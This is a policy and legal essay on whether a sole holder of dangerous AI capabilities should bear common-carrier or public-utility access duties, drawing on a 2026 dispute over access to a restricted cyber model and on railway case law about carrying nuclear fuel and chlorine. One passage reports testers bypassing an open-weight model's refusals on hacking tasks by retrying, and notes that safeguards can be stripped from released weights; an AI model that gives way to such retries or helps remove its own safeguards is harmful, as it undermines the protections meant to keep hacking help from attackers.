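# Common-Carrier and Public-Utility Access Duties for a Sole Holder of Dangerous AI

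## Restricted AI models and the duties of monopolies

Railways, telephone companies and electricity suppliers have often been monopolies. Many governments let them remain so on condition that they serve everyone who made a reasonable request, treat similar customers alike, and charge prices that a public body had reviewed. These obligations are called access duties, and the businesses bound by them are called common carriers or public utilities. A similar bargain might suit artificial intelligence, where one company or state could become the sole holder of a dangerous capability. Would the states, firms and researchers without that capability accept a sole holder if the law guaranteed them use of it on fair terms?

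British banks faced a version of this problem in 2026. In April the American company Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, to a select group of organisations that included the American bank JPMorgan. Large British banks also wanted it, to find and fix flaws in their own systems. People familiar with the plans told Reuters that month that access for European banks might take days or weeks, but it took longer. At the end of May the governor of the Bank of England, Andrew Bailey, said that Anthropic was willing to share the model on a trial basis but that the process seemed to be stuck in Washington (Milliken, 2026, *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says*). In mid-July only a handful of banks in Britain had the model, mainly the local arms of American lenders, and the big British banks still had no date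 for access (Seers, *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*).

If the law had required Anthropic to serve those banks on the same terms as JPMorgan, at a price subject to review, and to keep serving them, how much would the banks or the British government still have had to complain about?

### Why companies restrict some models

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and its skill at security comes from its skill at programming. Anthropic's page on *Project Glasswing*, the programme through which it chose the model's first users, explains that a model that can understand and change complicated software can also find and fix the mistakes in it.

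A software flaw is useful to whoever finds it first, because the software's maker can repair it and an attacker can write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in. The repair can also help an attacker, since it shows where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the research group's findings, includes a case from October 2026 in which the model GLM 5.3 worked from security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. It turned them into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

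Biology presents the same difficulty. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the product page for the late-2026 version, reports that the model scored 85.1% on a test of designing new proteins that bind to a chosen target. Drug researchers do this work routinely. Anthropic worries that advanced biological skill could also help somebody make a dangerous weapon, so it offers Mythos 5.2 only to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists. This makes it a restricted model, which is one that a company offers only to selected users because of the harm its capabilities could do.

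The public can buy Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with safeguards that block or limit its use in risky areas. A bank without clearance can therefore use the model, but it can't get the version with lowered safeguards that it needs for serious security testing.

### Weights and managed access

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without asking its maker. Some companies publish their weights. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that nobody can take back such a release, because people can copy the files, remove the safeguards and run the model unmonitored on private machines. Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't help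 much. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, occasionally refused one of AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

AISI lists several advantages of open weights for the people who use them. Users' data never goes back to the company that made the model, and that company can't alter or retire the copy they depend on. The second advantage is the main attraction for anyone afraid of being cut off.

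The alternative is managed access. The holder keeps the weights on systems it controls or trusts, and customers send in requests subject to identity checks, limits and monitoring. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, in its October 2026 version, is a detailed working example. An individual researcher shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A company gives its registration number and describes its security work. There are three tiers:

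- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and checking whether a suspected flaw is real.
- Red Team Access is for organisations that attack systems with the owner's permission, and allows up to 75 users.
- Specialized Access, for up to 25 users, covers offensive tests on systems such as power grids and the networks that carry transfers between banks. Anthropic reviews each of these applications with the US government.

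Anthropic requires most members to let it retain their data to look for misuse. It reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A rejected applicant can try again after seven days, but the rules mention no appeal outside the company. They also don't mention nationality, so on paper a British bank can now apply on the same terms as an American one. But the bank still needs a review involving the US government if it wants to attack-test its payment links at the highest tier.

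A tighter form of managed access gives customers no direct use of the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products that run the model in the background and return only a finished item, such as a suggested patch. A user who can't type instructions to the model is much less able to steer it towards writing an exploit. For a bank that mostly wants flaws in its software found and fixed, this may be nearly as useful as direct access.

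### Three legal routes to compulsory access

Common carriage is the oldest of these duties. English judges developed it for trades such as ferrymen and carters, and legislatures later wrote versions of it into statutes for railways and telephones. A business that offers its service to the public at large must accept anyone who makes a reasonable request and pays a reasonable charge. The business needn't be a monopoly, so several competing carters in one town could all be common carriers. A customer whom the carrier turns away without good reason can sue or, where a statute provides for it, complain to a regulator.

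Legislatures create public-utility regulation and usually assign it to a permanent commission. Whether it applies depends on the nature of the service and its market. Sitaraman (2026), in *AI as a Public Utility*, describes the test as one of family resemblance. The typical utility is a service that many other activities rely on, in a market where competition works badly, perhaps because one network can serve everybody more cheaply than two. American law has at various times treated grain elevators, banks and blacksmiths who shoe horses as utilities. The commission continuously supervises quality and the duty to serve. It also conducts rate review, approving the monopolist's prices, usually based on its costs plus a fair return.

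The two bodies of law overlap, and railways fell under both. *Why The Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* (Nie, Skeadas and colleagues, 2025) recounts that, before regulation, Standard Oil secretly obtained rebates of up to 50% from railway companies while farmers and small businesses paid the full price. The nondiscrimination rule prohibits this by requiring equal terms for customers in similar situations, but it allows different terms when there is a relevant reason. A railway may charge more for a heavier load, and the supplier of a dangerous AI model could presumably turn away a customer who fails a security check. To keep that exception from making the rule ineffective, the supplier would need an eligibility test, meaning published conditions that a user must meet before the duty to serve applies.

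The essential-facilities doctrine belongs to competition law and is much narrower. It applies when a monopolist refuses to supply an input that its rivals need and can't reasonably duplicate. A textbook example is a bridge that is the only way for trains to enter a city. A court or competition authority, rather than a standing supervisor, reviews the refusal afterwards and can order the monopolist to deal with its rivals if it finds an abuse.

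A British bank seeking access to Mythos would fare differently under common-carrier, public-utility and essential-facilities law. Under common-carrier law, it would argue that Anthropic sells AI to the public, and Anthropic would reply that it has only ever offered Mythos to a chosen few. That reply is hard to answer, because the duty applies only to businesses that serve the public at large. Under utility law, a legislature can impose the duty whatever the company says about itself, but the bank would have to wait for the legislature to act. The essential-facilities doctrine fits worst, because a bank doesn't compete with Anthropic. A security firm would have a better claim if it sold flaw-scanning in competition with Claude Security, which Anthropic runs on Mythos. Judges and legislators also developed all three doctrines mainly with domestic customers in mind, and the British complaint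 was about a foreign supplier.

### Three ways to be the only supplier

A sole holder is the one company, state or consortium that controls a given dangerous capability. It can become one through a technical lead, a legal monopoly or, if it is a state, control of several companies at once.

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months. Legislation and lawsuits commonly take longer than that, so an access duty would have to be in force before a company gained its lead to do those denied access much good.

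A legal monopoly would last as long as the law behind it. No AI company has one over dangerous capabilities, but a government could create one by licensing a single developer and forbidding everyone else to build models above some level of ability. An access duty fits this case most naturally because the government can attach conditions to the monopoly it grants, much as it did with telephone and electricity companies.

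State control is harder to deal with. In June 2026 a US order cut off the European Union's cybersecurity agency from Mythos, while some early testers kept their access (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*). Later that month the US government allowed the model's release to more than 100 American organisations (Fatimah, 2026, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*). If one government can restrict every leading supplier this way, a foreign customer gains little from having several to choose from. An access duty on the company wouldn't help either, unless it also bound that government.

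Strict sole control is still partly hypothetical, because in late 2026 several firms hold comparable capabilities. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a restricted cyber model in May, a month after Mythos appeared. By early June OpenAI had offered GPT-5.5 to nine major British banks, and Japan had accepted a similar offer for its financial institutions, according to Cyber Daily's *Japanese and UK banks look to OpenAI as Anthropic denies Mythos access* (2026). Anthropic maintained that Mythos was more capable, but AISI had tested both models and put them at a similar level. So the British banks had a substitute at the height of the dispute. Washington evidently controlled OpenAI less tightly than Anthropic, and Bailey told his interviewer that he couldn't explain why.

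Since then, it has been less clear whether any one company leads. Anthropic reports 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 on CyScenarioBench, a test of cyber skill, against 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, but the two scores come from different sets of tasks, so the difference is hard to interpret. In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in cyber skills, though it warned that this didn't show whether they would match the recent jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In October, Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months. Based on these figures, sole control through a technical lead might come and go with each new model. To study a lasting version, one has to imagine a law that creates it or a government that takes charge of the whole industry.

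### Who is left out, and what they want

The excluded parties are states, firms and researchers that have a lawful use for the capability but don't control it, and they don't all want the same thing.

States want security, and most would also like independence. They can be quite practical about security. Frank Elderson, a senior banking supervisor at the European Central Bank, confirmed in May that euro area banks had no access to Mythos and told the banks that this was no excuse for inaction (Reuters, *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks*, 2026). Bailey argued that banks are too interconnected for any country to protect only its own.

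Seers reports that Harriet Rees, the British government's adviser on AI in banking, concluded from the Mythos affair that Britain should build its own models and cultivate suppliers outside the United States, naming France and China. An access duty could largely meet Bailey's concern, but it would do much less to provide the independence Rees wants, because a country with a legal right to service still depends on the supplier and on whoever enforces the right. The most such a country could get is supply assurance, a promise that service will continue on agreed terms even if the supplier's interests change.

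Firms mostly want to get an input when their competitors do. Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, said in April that all relevant institutions should have access "to avoid competitive distortions", according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). Neither he nor Bailey objected to the price. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads) for Mythos Preview, and the starting price for Mythos 5.2 is $8. For firms in the banks' position, nondiscrimination matters much more than rate review, at least while rival suppliers exist.

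Researchers want to study the models and check what their makers say about them. A useful example is AISI's comparison of Mythos with GPT-5.5, which was possible only because AISI could test both. Independent researchers can apply for the lowest tier of Anthropic's cyber programme, which lowers the cyber safeguards but keeps those for biology. But AISI points out that some safety research needs the weights themselves, including part of the work of its own model transparency team. An access duty limited to managed access would leave that research to the holder's own staff and any outsiders the holder chose to trust with the weights.

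## The moral argument for exclusive control with fair access

A defender of exclusive control could offer the banks, governments and researchers who went without Mythos a single bargain. One party keeps the dangerous capability, and the law makes it serve everybody else. Written out as an argument, the bargain has four premises and a conclusion:

1. If many parties hold the capability, there is a serious risk of catastrophe.
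2. A single holder lowers that risk.
3. Exclusion wrongs the other parties only through what it costs them.
4. An access duty removes those costs.
5. So one party may acceptably hold the capability alone, provided it is under an access duty.

### The danger of many holders

Suppose each party with some capability has an independent 1% chance per year of causing a disaster with it, whether through malice, carelessness or theft. With *n* holders, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 1% for one holder, about 10% for ten and 63% for a hundred. The 1% is only an illustration, but the total risk rises with the number of holders for any fixed chance per holder.

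Expert opinion supports the worry, but not any particular number. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, describes the development and spread of models capable of cyberattacks or bioengineering as a low-probability but high-impact risk. However, it treats development and spread as a single risk, some of which would remain even with only one developer.

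Premise 1 is also more convincing for some capabilities than for others. Spreading the skill of finding software flaws helps defenders as well as attackers. Protecting people against a new pathogen takes longer than patching a program, so advocates of sole control would do best to start with biology.

Each customer the law requires the holder to serve is another party who might misuse the capability. If each were as dangerous as an independent holder, the access duty would bring back the risk that justified exclusive control. Exclusive control with fair access therefore works only if a monitored customer is much less dangerous than a party with its own copy. Managed access is meant to reduce the danger from customers to that level.

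### Hobbes and the single holder

The classic argument for concentrating power is in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). Hobbes thought that people without a common ruler are equal in that the weakest can kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others. Each has reason to fear the rest and to strike first, even if nobody wants a fight. Hobbes's solution is for everyone to agree to obey one sovereign. *Hobbes and the Leviathan* quotes the passage in which he calls this sovereign the "mortal god" to whom they owe their "peace and defence".

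A dangerous AI capability makes Hobbes's problem worse, because it could let a small group kill a great many people, and because rivals who fear each other may race to get it. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures, considers merging all transformative AI development into one heavily regulated monopoly or international consortium, which would have nobody to race. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* considers merging only Western work on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). Western developers would stop racing each other, and one project might be easier to guard, but China might speed up in response.

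However, the holder's own 1% might rise. With no rival able to resist it, a sole holder would be more tempted to abuse its position and could do more damage. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a country or company could turn a temporary lead into permanent dominance, such as by filing enormous numbers of patents or shaping regulation in its favour. *The Tragedy of Productivity* concedes that "the cure might be worse than the disease", and Forethought tentatively guesses that centralising would be bad because of the risks from concentrated power.

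*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more carefully that concentration alone doesn't establish a catastrophe, and that anyone who predicts one has to explain why the available ways of correcting the holder would fail. That seems right, and it qualifies premise 2, so that one holder is safer than many only if somebody can correct it.

Hobbes gives the sole holder limited support. He saw that kings stood armed against each other like gladiators, but he thought this much less miserable than life among individuals with no ruler, and he didn't call for a world sovereign. He also held that subjects owe obedience only for as long as the sovereign can protect them, which is a demanding condition for an AI holder. If it denies other countries a capability in the name of safety, then leaves their banks exposed to attackers with tools nearly as good, it gives those countries a reason to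 stop cooperating. So a Hobbesian holder would have to provide access wherever the excluded couldn't protect themselves without it. It wouldn't owe them fair prices or a hearing, because Hobbes's sovereign makes no promise to its subjects.

Matthew Hale, an English judge of the same century, had a better idea of what an owner might owe its customers. In a treatise on ports, he wrote that the owner of a wharf may normally charge whatever customers agree to pay. But if it is the only wharf in the port, or the only one the Crown has licensed, the charges must be reasonable, because the wharf is now "affected with a public interest". The first case corresponds to a technical lead and the second to a legal monopoly. The US Supreme Court took up Hale's phrase in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877). *Democratizing the platforms* (Pickard, 2022) describes how American public-utility regulation then grew out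 of the idea as a way to curb corporate power.

Hale's owner keeps the wharf. The duties accompany exclusive control and don't challenge it, which is just what the bargain over AI needs.

### Five losses

A duty to provide fair access compensates excluded parties much better for some losses than for others, so it helps to consider five losses separately.

- **Use of the capability.** A duty to serve gives this back to everyone who passes the eligibility test, except for work that needs the weights, such as some safety research.
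- **Fair terms.** A holder under no duty could serve one bank months after its rival, charge it more or give it a weaker version. Nondiscrimination and rate review deal with this, as long as somebody outside the company can see what each customer gets.
- **Reliability of supply.** Sitaraman counts continuity of service among the aims of utility law, so the duty helps here too. But a legislature can repeal the duty and a government can override it, so the excluded party also needs supply assurance.
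- **A share in decisions.** Somebody has to decide who is eligible, what the holder may do with the capability itself, and whether to build a more dangerous successor. A customer, as a customer, has no vote on any of this.
- **The ability to build its own.** If the holder merely has a technical lead, a duty to serve leaves this ability as it was. If the law creates the monopoly, the bargain takes the ability away.

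"Costs" in premises 3 and 4 could mean all five losses or only some. If it means only the losses of use, terms and supply, an access duty can remove most of the costs, but premise 3 is doubtful because exclusion may also wrong people in other ways. If it also includes the losses of decisions and independence, premise 3 is easier to believe, but premise 4 is false. The defender needs one meaning that makes both premises true, and the obvious way to get it is to deny that the loss of decisions or independence is a wrong at all.

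Many economists would sympathise with this view. *The Curse of Bigness Revisited*, a conference paper that attacks it, says conventional economists don't object to private control of essential services as long as the owners don't overcharge.

The water crisis in Flint, Michigan, counts against the view that service is all that matters. The legal scholar K. Sabeel Rahman (2018), in *Infrastructural Exclusion and the Fight for the City*, describes how the state put the city under an emergency manager who could displace its elected officials. To save money, the city's managers drew water from the Flint River and left out the chemicals that prevent corrosion. Lead from the old pipes poisoned the supply, and for months the state's environmental agency insisted that the water was safe. Residents had running water but little say over the people whose decisions poisoned it. Rahman concludes that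 access is only part of the problem with such services and that power is the deeper problem. Flint shows that a share in decisions protects the quality of what people receive, but it doesn't show that having no share would have been a wrong if the water had stayed clean.

A nearer precedent for rejecting premise 4 is *Illinois Central Railroad v. Illinois* (1892), also in Rahman's article. Illinois had granted a railway company title to Chicago's harbour, with restrictions meant to protect public access. The Supreme Court struck down the grant anyway, because a state could not give away its general control of navigable water. Protecting public access therefore didn't make private control acceptable. But the public had the harbour before the railway did, whereas an AI company builds its own model. Rahman also notes that some scholars think broad readings of the public trust doctrine rest on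 a historical mistake.

It is harder to argue that a country is wronged when it can't build its own dangerous capability. In *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2016) argues that a people can claim protection only for choices that all peoples could be free to make together, which he calls sovereign liberties. These don't include interfering with other peoples or unilaterally adding to global dangers, such as his examples of climate change and antibiotic-resistant bacteria. If premise 1 is true, a national programme for designing pathogens with AI looks like another example, and a government denied one has lost something it had no right to.

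The test also applies to the holder. If all peoples can't safely have the capability together, then no people can claim it as a liberty, including the one that got it first. The holder would need some other right to it, presumably as a trustee on terms that the others had helped to set, which would require much more of it than serving customers fairly.

### The well-served customer who can still be cut off

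Pettit belongs to a school of thought called republicanism, named after ancient Rome rather than the American party. Its central value is "independence from arbitrary power" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) explains that a person is dominated in a choice when another agent can interfere in it more or less at will. Interfering can mean removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, misrepresenting it, or threatening to do any of these. He imagines an employer who could fire a worker for speaking about the government but doesn't, so the worker speaks freely, but only with the employer's permission.

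A bank that depends on a restricted model is in the same position if the holder can withdraw it at will. The bank might get excellent service for years and still have reason to be careful about publishing an embarrassing test result or backing a regulation that the holder disliked. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025), which applies republican ideas to AI, quotes Pettit's line that freedom requires "that there be no doorkeeper who can close a door".

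Good intentions don't remove the problem. Pettit's 2016 article gives the example of a benevolent colonial government, which may protect its subjects well but is under no pressure to continue. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a future in which the first project to build AGI decides what happens next for the world. The project might hand power back to others, "but that would be the project's choice".

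Pettit would deny that every shop dominates its customers just because it could refuse to sell to them. He cares most about the choices that matter for living well in a society, and people need only enough security to look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. A customer with several bakers to choose from has that security. British banks had some of it in 2026, because they could turn to OpenAI. The objection applies fully only where there is one supplier of something its customers can't do without.

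Pettit's critic Niko Kolodny would object even in that case. Kolodny thinks the more serious wrong is being ranked below another person, and that ranking an individual below a collective body is a category mistake. On this view, a citizen who depended on a foreign company wouldn't be its inferior. Pettit agrees that the domination of a collective matters only through its effects on individuals, but it does affect them. If an outsider can punish a government's choices, the citizens who elected that government no longer control it.

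### Taking away the "at will"

The natural reply to Pettit is to have a court or a commission oversee how the holder treats its customers. In *Shepard v. Milwaukee Gas Light* (1858), which Rahman discusses, a gas company refused to supply a shopkeeper whose shop was already connected to its main. The Wisconsin court held that the company had "no right to govern the people at large" and that its conditions of service had to be reasonable and not arbitrary. After that, a gas company could still turn customers away, but only for reasons it could defend to a judge.

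Republican theory can allow exclusive control with fair access. Pettit uses "arbitrary" to mean roughly "unchecked", so a checked power to refuse service needn't dominate anybody. Under his tough-luck test, people who lose out from a law can regard their loss as bad luck if it comes from a system whose terms they help impose, and not from a hostile or partial will. The test is for states, but it also suits licensing decisions. A bank that fails a published security check, hears the reasons and loses an independent appeal can regard its refusal as bad luck. The British banks waiting for Mythos had no assurance of such a process.

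Within one country, then, the republican objection doesn't defeat the bargain but makes it more demanding. The holder must give notice and reasons before it cuts off a customer, and the customer must be able to appeal to someone the holder doesn't control. The regulator needs oversight too, as Flint showed. Rahman (2018), in *Infrastructural Regulation and the New Utilities*, calls for oversight that is itself more democratically accountable. Customers who can vote for the legislature that the regulator answers to regain some of their say in decisions.

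### No commission above states

This reply is much weaker across borders. A British bank might win its case in an American court, but Congress could change the law the next year, or the executive could issue another order like the one that cut off the EU's cybersecurity agency. British voters don't elect either of them. If the holder is itself a state, it would be ruling on complaints against itself.

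Wood, in *Republican International Relations*, concludes that freedom from domination between states would require working towards a global state. Pettit thinks separate states could secure this freedom if they agreed on their liberties and weaker states joined together to defend them. His test is whether any country's representatives have to adopt the "mealy-mouthed tones of the supplicant" when they talk to those of other countries. An arrangement that left a finance minister pleading for access to a model would fail that test, even if the plea succeeded.

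A holder state could bind itself by treaty, but others would have to believe the treaty would last. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study a larger promise, that the United States will not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. They identify two difficulties. First, the promise has to hold after the holder has become far stronger, so the penalty for breaking it must exceed what even an aggressive government would gain. Second, the government may change, so its good intentions today prove little about its successor's. They also doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary.

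A promise to keep supplying a service should be easier to make credible, because the supplier usually gains less by breaking it. But the government is just as likely to change, and a new one might not keep the promise. Buyers of American uranium enrichment faced this risk in the 1970s.

Patell and Guest's stronger option is a foreclosure guarantee, an action that would make it difficult or impossible for the holder to do what others fear. For supply, that might mean running the model in data centres in several countries, so that no single government could switch it off everywhere. But each site would give thieves another place to steal the weights, so a stronger guarantee of supply would sacrifice some of the safety that justified having a single holder. An international consortium, of the kind the philosopher William MacAskill has proposed, would instead give other states a share in the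 holder's decisions.

### What the excluded would accept, and what they should

Excluded parties might accept unfair terms or refuse fair ones, so their actual response can't settle whether the bargain is acceptable. A bank with no other supplier will accept almost any terms. A government may refuse a fair offer out of pride, or because it misjudges what the holder can do.

Pettit's standard for what people could reasonably accept within a state is that the terms be agreeable to everyone who accepts that they are not special. It doesn't require everyone to agree to each decision. Applied between states, the standard rules out a government that wants the capability for itself but would deny it to its neighbours, as well as a holder that asks for everyone's trust but won't submit to anyone's review. Harriet Rees's advice that Britain should build its own models is plainly reasonable for ordinary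 models. But if a capability becomes more dangerous with every extra holder, Britain would have to explain why it should be the exception.

Philosophers also disagree about who is entitled to reasonable terms. Pettit's ideal protects free peoples, whose members control their own state. *The Domination of States* argues against him that every state has a claim not to be dominated, whether or not it represents its people. If Pettit is right, a holder could limit its duty to democracies and their firms. But if every state has this claim, an American holder would also owe China something, perhaps help securing hospitals and power stations, and would need an eligibility test that separates those uses from military ones.

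Even so, the arrangement's safety depends partly on whether rivals accept it in practice. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that a project aiming at a monopoly over advanced AI would alarm other states, which could watch its main facility by satellite and attack before the project succeeded. Patell and Guest add that a state might attack because it perceives a severe threat, even one that isn't technically possible. If excluded states respond with sabotage or a secret race, the sole holder hasn't lowered the risk of catastrophe, and premise 2 fails along with the reason for exclusive control. So a prudent holder might have to offer these states more than fairness requires.

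## Legal evidence: the duty to serve, and dangerous cargo

If one company has exclusive control, fair access requires a law that can make it serve customers it would rather turn away, even when the service is dangerous. American railways have worked under such a law for more than a century. It obliges them to carry chlorine and used nuclear fuel, and they have gone to court several times to escape it, losing most of the cases. These cases are the closest legal parallel to a duty to supply a dangerous AI model.

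### From inns to telephones

English judges once recognised a group of public callings, trades whose members had to serve anyone who asked. As Ray recounts in *Off the Rails*, a 2024 history of common carriage, the group shrank to innkeepers and carriers, who had to accept all comers and take strict care of them or their goods. A business came under the duty by "holding out", or presenting itself as open to the public. Judges thought that travellers and shippers were easy to exploit. Someone who reached a strange town after dark, for example, had no power to bargain.

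Ray finds a separate line of cases about businesses that had accepted a privilege from the government, such as a legal monopoly, public money or the power to take land. In return, judges required these businesses to serve the whole public. Hale's licensed wharf is one example, and *Allnutt v. Inglis* (1810) is another. The London Dock Company had a licence to store imported wine before the importers paid import duty on it, and it thought it could charge whatever it liked for its own warehouses. Lord Ellenborough answered that if it took the benefit of a monopoly, it had to perform the obligation that came with it, on reasonable terms.

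Railways fitted both lines of cases, because they offered to carry anybody's freight and had used government powers to take the land for their tracks. The owners of Chicago's grain warehouses had no franchise from the state, but in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877) the Supreme Court still let Illinois cap their prices. It reasoned that owners who devote their property to a use in which the public has an interest must accept some public control. Ray thinks this distorted the whole doctrine, because almost any large business could qualify.

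The disagreement matters for an AI company that merely has a technical lead. Under Ray's tests, it would owe no common carrier's duty because it carries neither people nor goods and holds no government privilege. If a government licensed a company as the only developer, that company would be in the London Dock Company's position. Under the reasoning in *Munn*, a legislature could regulate either company.

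Congress imposed common-carrier duties on railways in the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, which created the Interstate Commerce Commission to supervise them. The Communications Act of 1934 used much of the same language for telephone and telegraph companies. By naming the industries they covered, both acts removed much of the argument about who counts as a common carrier.

### How the duty works

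Suppose a chemical maker in Utah wants to send chlorine to Texas and can't agree on a private contract with the railway that serves its plant. The chemical maker can still ask the railway for a rate, and if the request is reasonable, the railway must quote one and carry the cargo. Federal law doesn't define "reasonable", so regulators look at the circumstances.

The railway sets out its prices and conditions in a tariff, a standing list of terms for shippers that haven't negotiated their own. Before 1980 the published rate was the only lawful one, which ruled out secret rebates like those Standard Oil had obtained. Railways can now also sign private contracts. They can write a tariff without the shippers' agreement, but the Surface Transportation Board confirmed in a 2026 letter that they must give 20 days' notice of changed terms and that their practices must be reasonable.

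For railways, the nondiscrimination rule bans undue preference. Shippers can complain to the Surface Transportation Board, which replaced the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1996. The Congressional Research Service's *The Surface Transportation Board (STB)* describes the Board as an independent federal agency for the economic regulation of carriers. The Board can order a railway to quote a rate, drop an unreasonable practice or lower a price.

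Nachbar's *The Public Network* quotes an 1892 Supreme Court opinion in which the common-law duty was only to carry for everyone who applied, in the order their goods arrived, at a reasonable charge. The owner can no longer choose who uses the property but keeps most of the economic benefit of owning it, which helps explain why a company might tolerate the duty.

Anthropic's cyber programme already has something like a tariff, in its published tiers and conditions, but it has no equivalent of the Board.

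### When a carrier may refuse

Lack of capacity has long excused a refusal to serve. In *Lane v. Cotton* (1701), Chief Justice Holt said that a traveller could sue an innkeeper who turned him away while there was room, and that a merchant could sue a carrier who refused his goods when the carrier's horses weren't loaded. Nachbar notes that most common carriers have no duty to expand when demand grows, while many utilities do.

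Legislators can change how far the excuse goes. In 1916 the Supreme Court held that the Interstate Commerce Commission couldn't order a railway to acquire more tank cars. A year later Congress gave the Commission power over the supply of cars, according to the Sixth Circuit's *Akron, Canton & Youngstown Railroad Company v. Interstate Commerce Commission* (1979). The International Center for Law & Economics (2025) says that a railway still needn't commit unlimited resources to a request if that would put efficient operations at risk.

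Lack of capacity would be a convenient excuse for an AI company to refuse service, because a large model needs scarce chips that the company also wants for its own research. A duty to serve would therefore have to cover how the company divides its existing capacity, even if it didn't dictate how much to build.

Innkeepers could turn away people who wouldn't pay or who behaved badly, and utilities can disconnect customers for unpaid bills, usually after a warning. Carriers at common law could decline dangerous goods, and a modern railway can still reject a leaking tank car.

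Unlawful use is a more difficult ground for refusing service, because a carrier seldom knows what its customer will do. In *People v. Brophy* (1942), a California court said that a telephone company couldn't refuse a customer because it believed his calls would help other people break the law, just as a railway couldn't refuse a passenger because its staff believed he was travelling to commit a crime.

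A customer that disputes a refusal has to show that it made a proper request, and the carrier then needs good cause for refusing. A railway's dislike of the cargo isn't good cause. Its belief that the cargo is too dangerous might seem a better reason, and railways made that argument for decades.

### Spent nuclear fuel

Nuclear power stations have to move their spent fuel, the highly radioactive rods removed from reactors after use. During the 1960s and 1970s the eastern railways carried it but left it out of their tariffs. They preferred private contracts, which typically let the railway stop service whenever it chose, limited its liability for an accident, and required a special slow train of fewer than five cars. In 1976 a federal energy agency and several electricity companies complained to the Interstate Commerce Commission, which ordered 22 railways to publish rates for nuclear materials.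 The railways asked the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to cancel the order.

The 22 railways argued that they weren't common carriers of nuclear materials because they had never offered to carry them for the public. Anthropic could make much the same argument about Mythos. The Sixth Circuit accepted that carriers at common law could choose which goods to carry. But it held that the railways couldn't escape the duty by calling their contracts private, because Congress had made railways common carriers by statute, these railways had carried nuclear materials for years, and the country needed them to continue. The court also thought the duty was fair because the railways had received so much government help, including more than $2 billion that Congress had appropriated for loans to Conrail.

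The railways then argued that the cargo was too dangerous, pointing to their own "lamentably poor" safety records. The court replied that the Department of Transportation and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had already written rules for moving this material safely, and that a railway that thought the rules were too weak should tell those agencies. A railway had to accept any shipment that met the rules, but it could ask the Interstate Commerce Commission to approve stricter handling on its own line if it could show that this was reasonable.

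Refusing to carry the material would not obviously have made anyone safer. The Commission had found that moving it by lorry would take more, smaller shipments, which would raise the chance of an accident and expose more people to radiation even without one.

To comply with the Commission's order, the railways had meanwhile published tariffs that required special trains. These trains would carry no other freight and go no faster than 35 miles an hour, and when one met another train, one of them would have to stop while the other passed. The service cost several times as much as ordinary train service. The Commission rejected the requirement in 1980, and the railways appealed again.

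In *Consolidated Rail Corporation v. Interstate Commerce Commission* (1981), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, set out what a carrier must prove. An extra precaution has to bring a safety benefit that is worth its cost, and it has to be an economical way of getting that benefit. Where the safety agencies have written comprehensive rules, the court presumes that anything beyond them is unnecessary. The carrier can rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that:

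- the agencies meant their rules to be supplemented by others;
- they wrote the rules without knowing about the precaution;
- the railways had no real chance to propose it to them; or
- something unusual about this railway's routes makes it necessary there.

The railways could show none of these. Conrail had written to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1979 to urge special handling for dangerous shipments, but in 1980 the agency had considered and rejected special trains.

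The evidence on safety was less one-sided than this outcome suggests. An Interstate Commerce Commission environmental study used two models to estimate deaths from accidents. In the first, ordinary trains would cause one fatal cancer about every 1,660 years and special trains one every 6,250 years. In the second, ordinary trains would cause one every six months and special trains one every five years, a difference of nearly two deaths a year. The study also found that special trains slightly increased the risks of normal operation, and the railways offered little concrete evidence of their own. Even so, the case shows that a carrier must accept the agencies' view of how much safety is worth paying for, even when its own view is reasonable.

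### Chlorine through the cities

Chlorine is a toxic inhalation hazard, the American term for cargo that can poison people who breathe it. A derailment in South Carolina in 2005 released chlorine that killed nine people. Chlorine is also an ordinary industrial material that waterworks use to make water safe to drink.

In February 2009 Union Pacific asked the Surface Transportation Board whether it had to quote rates for chlorine that a customer wanted to send from Utah to four destinations in Texas and Louisiana. The journeys averaged 1,900 miles and passed through two areas the government had classed as high-threat cities, according to the Federal Register (2009). Union Pacific argued that the long journeys were an unnecessary risk because all four destinations had ample chlorine available within 300 miles.

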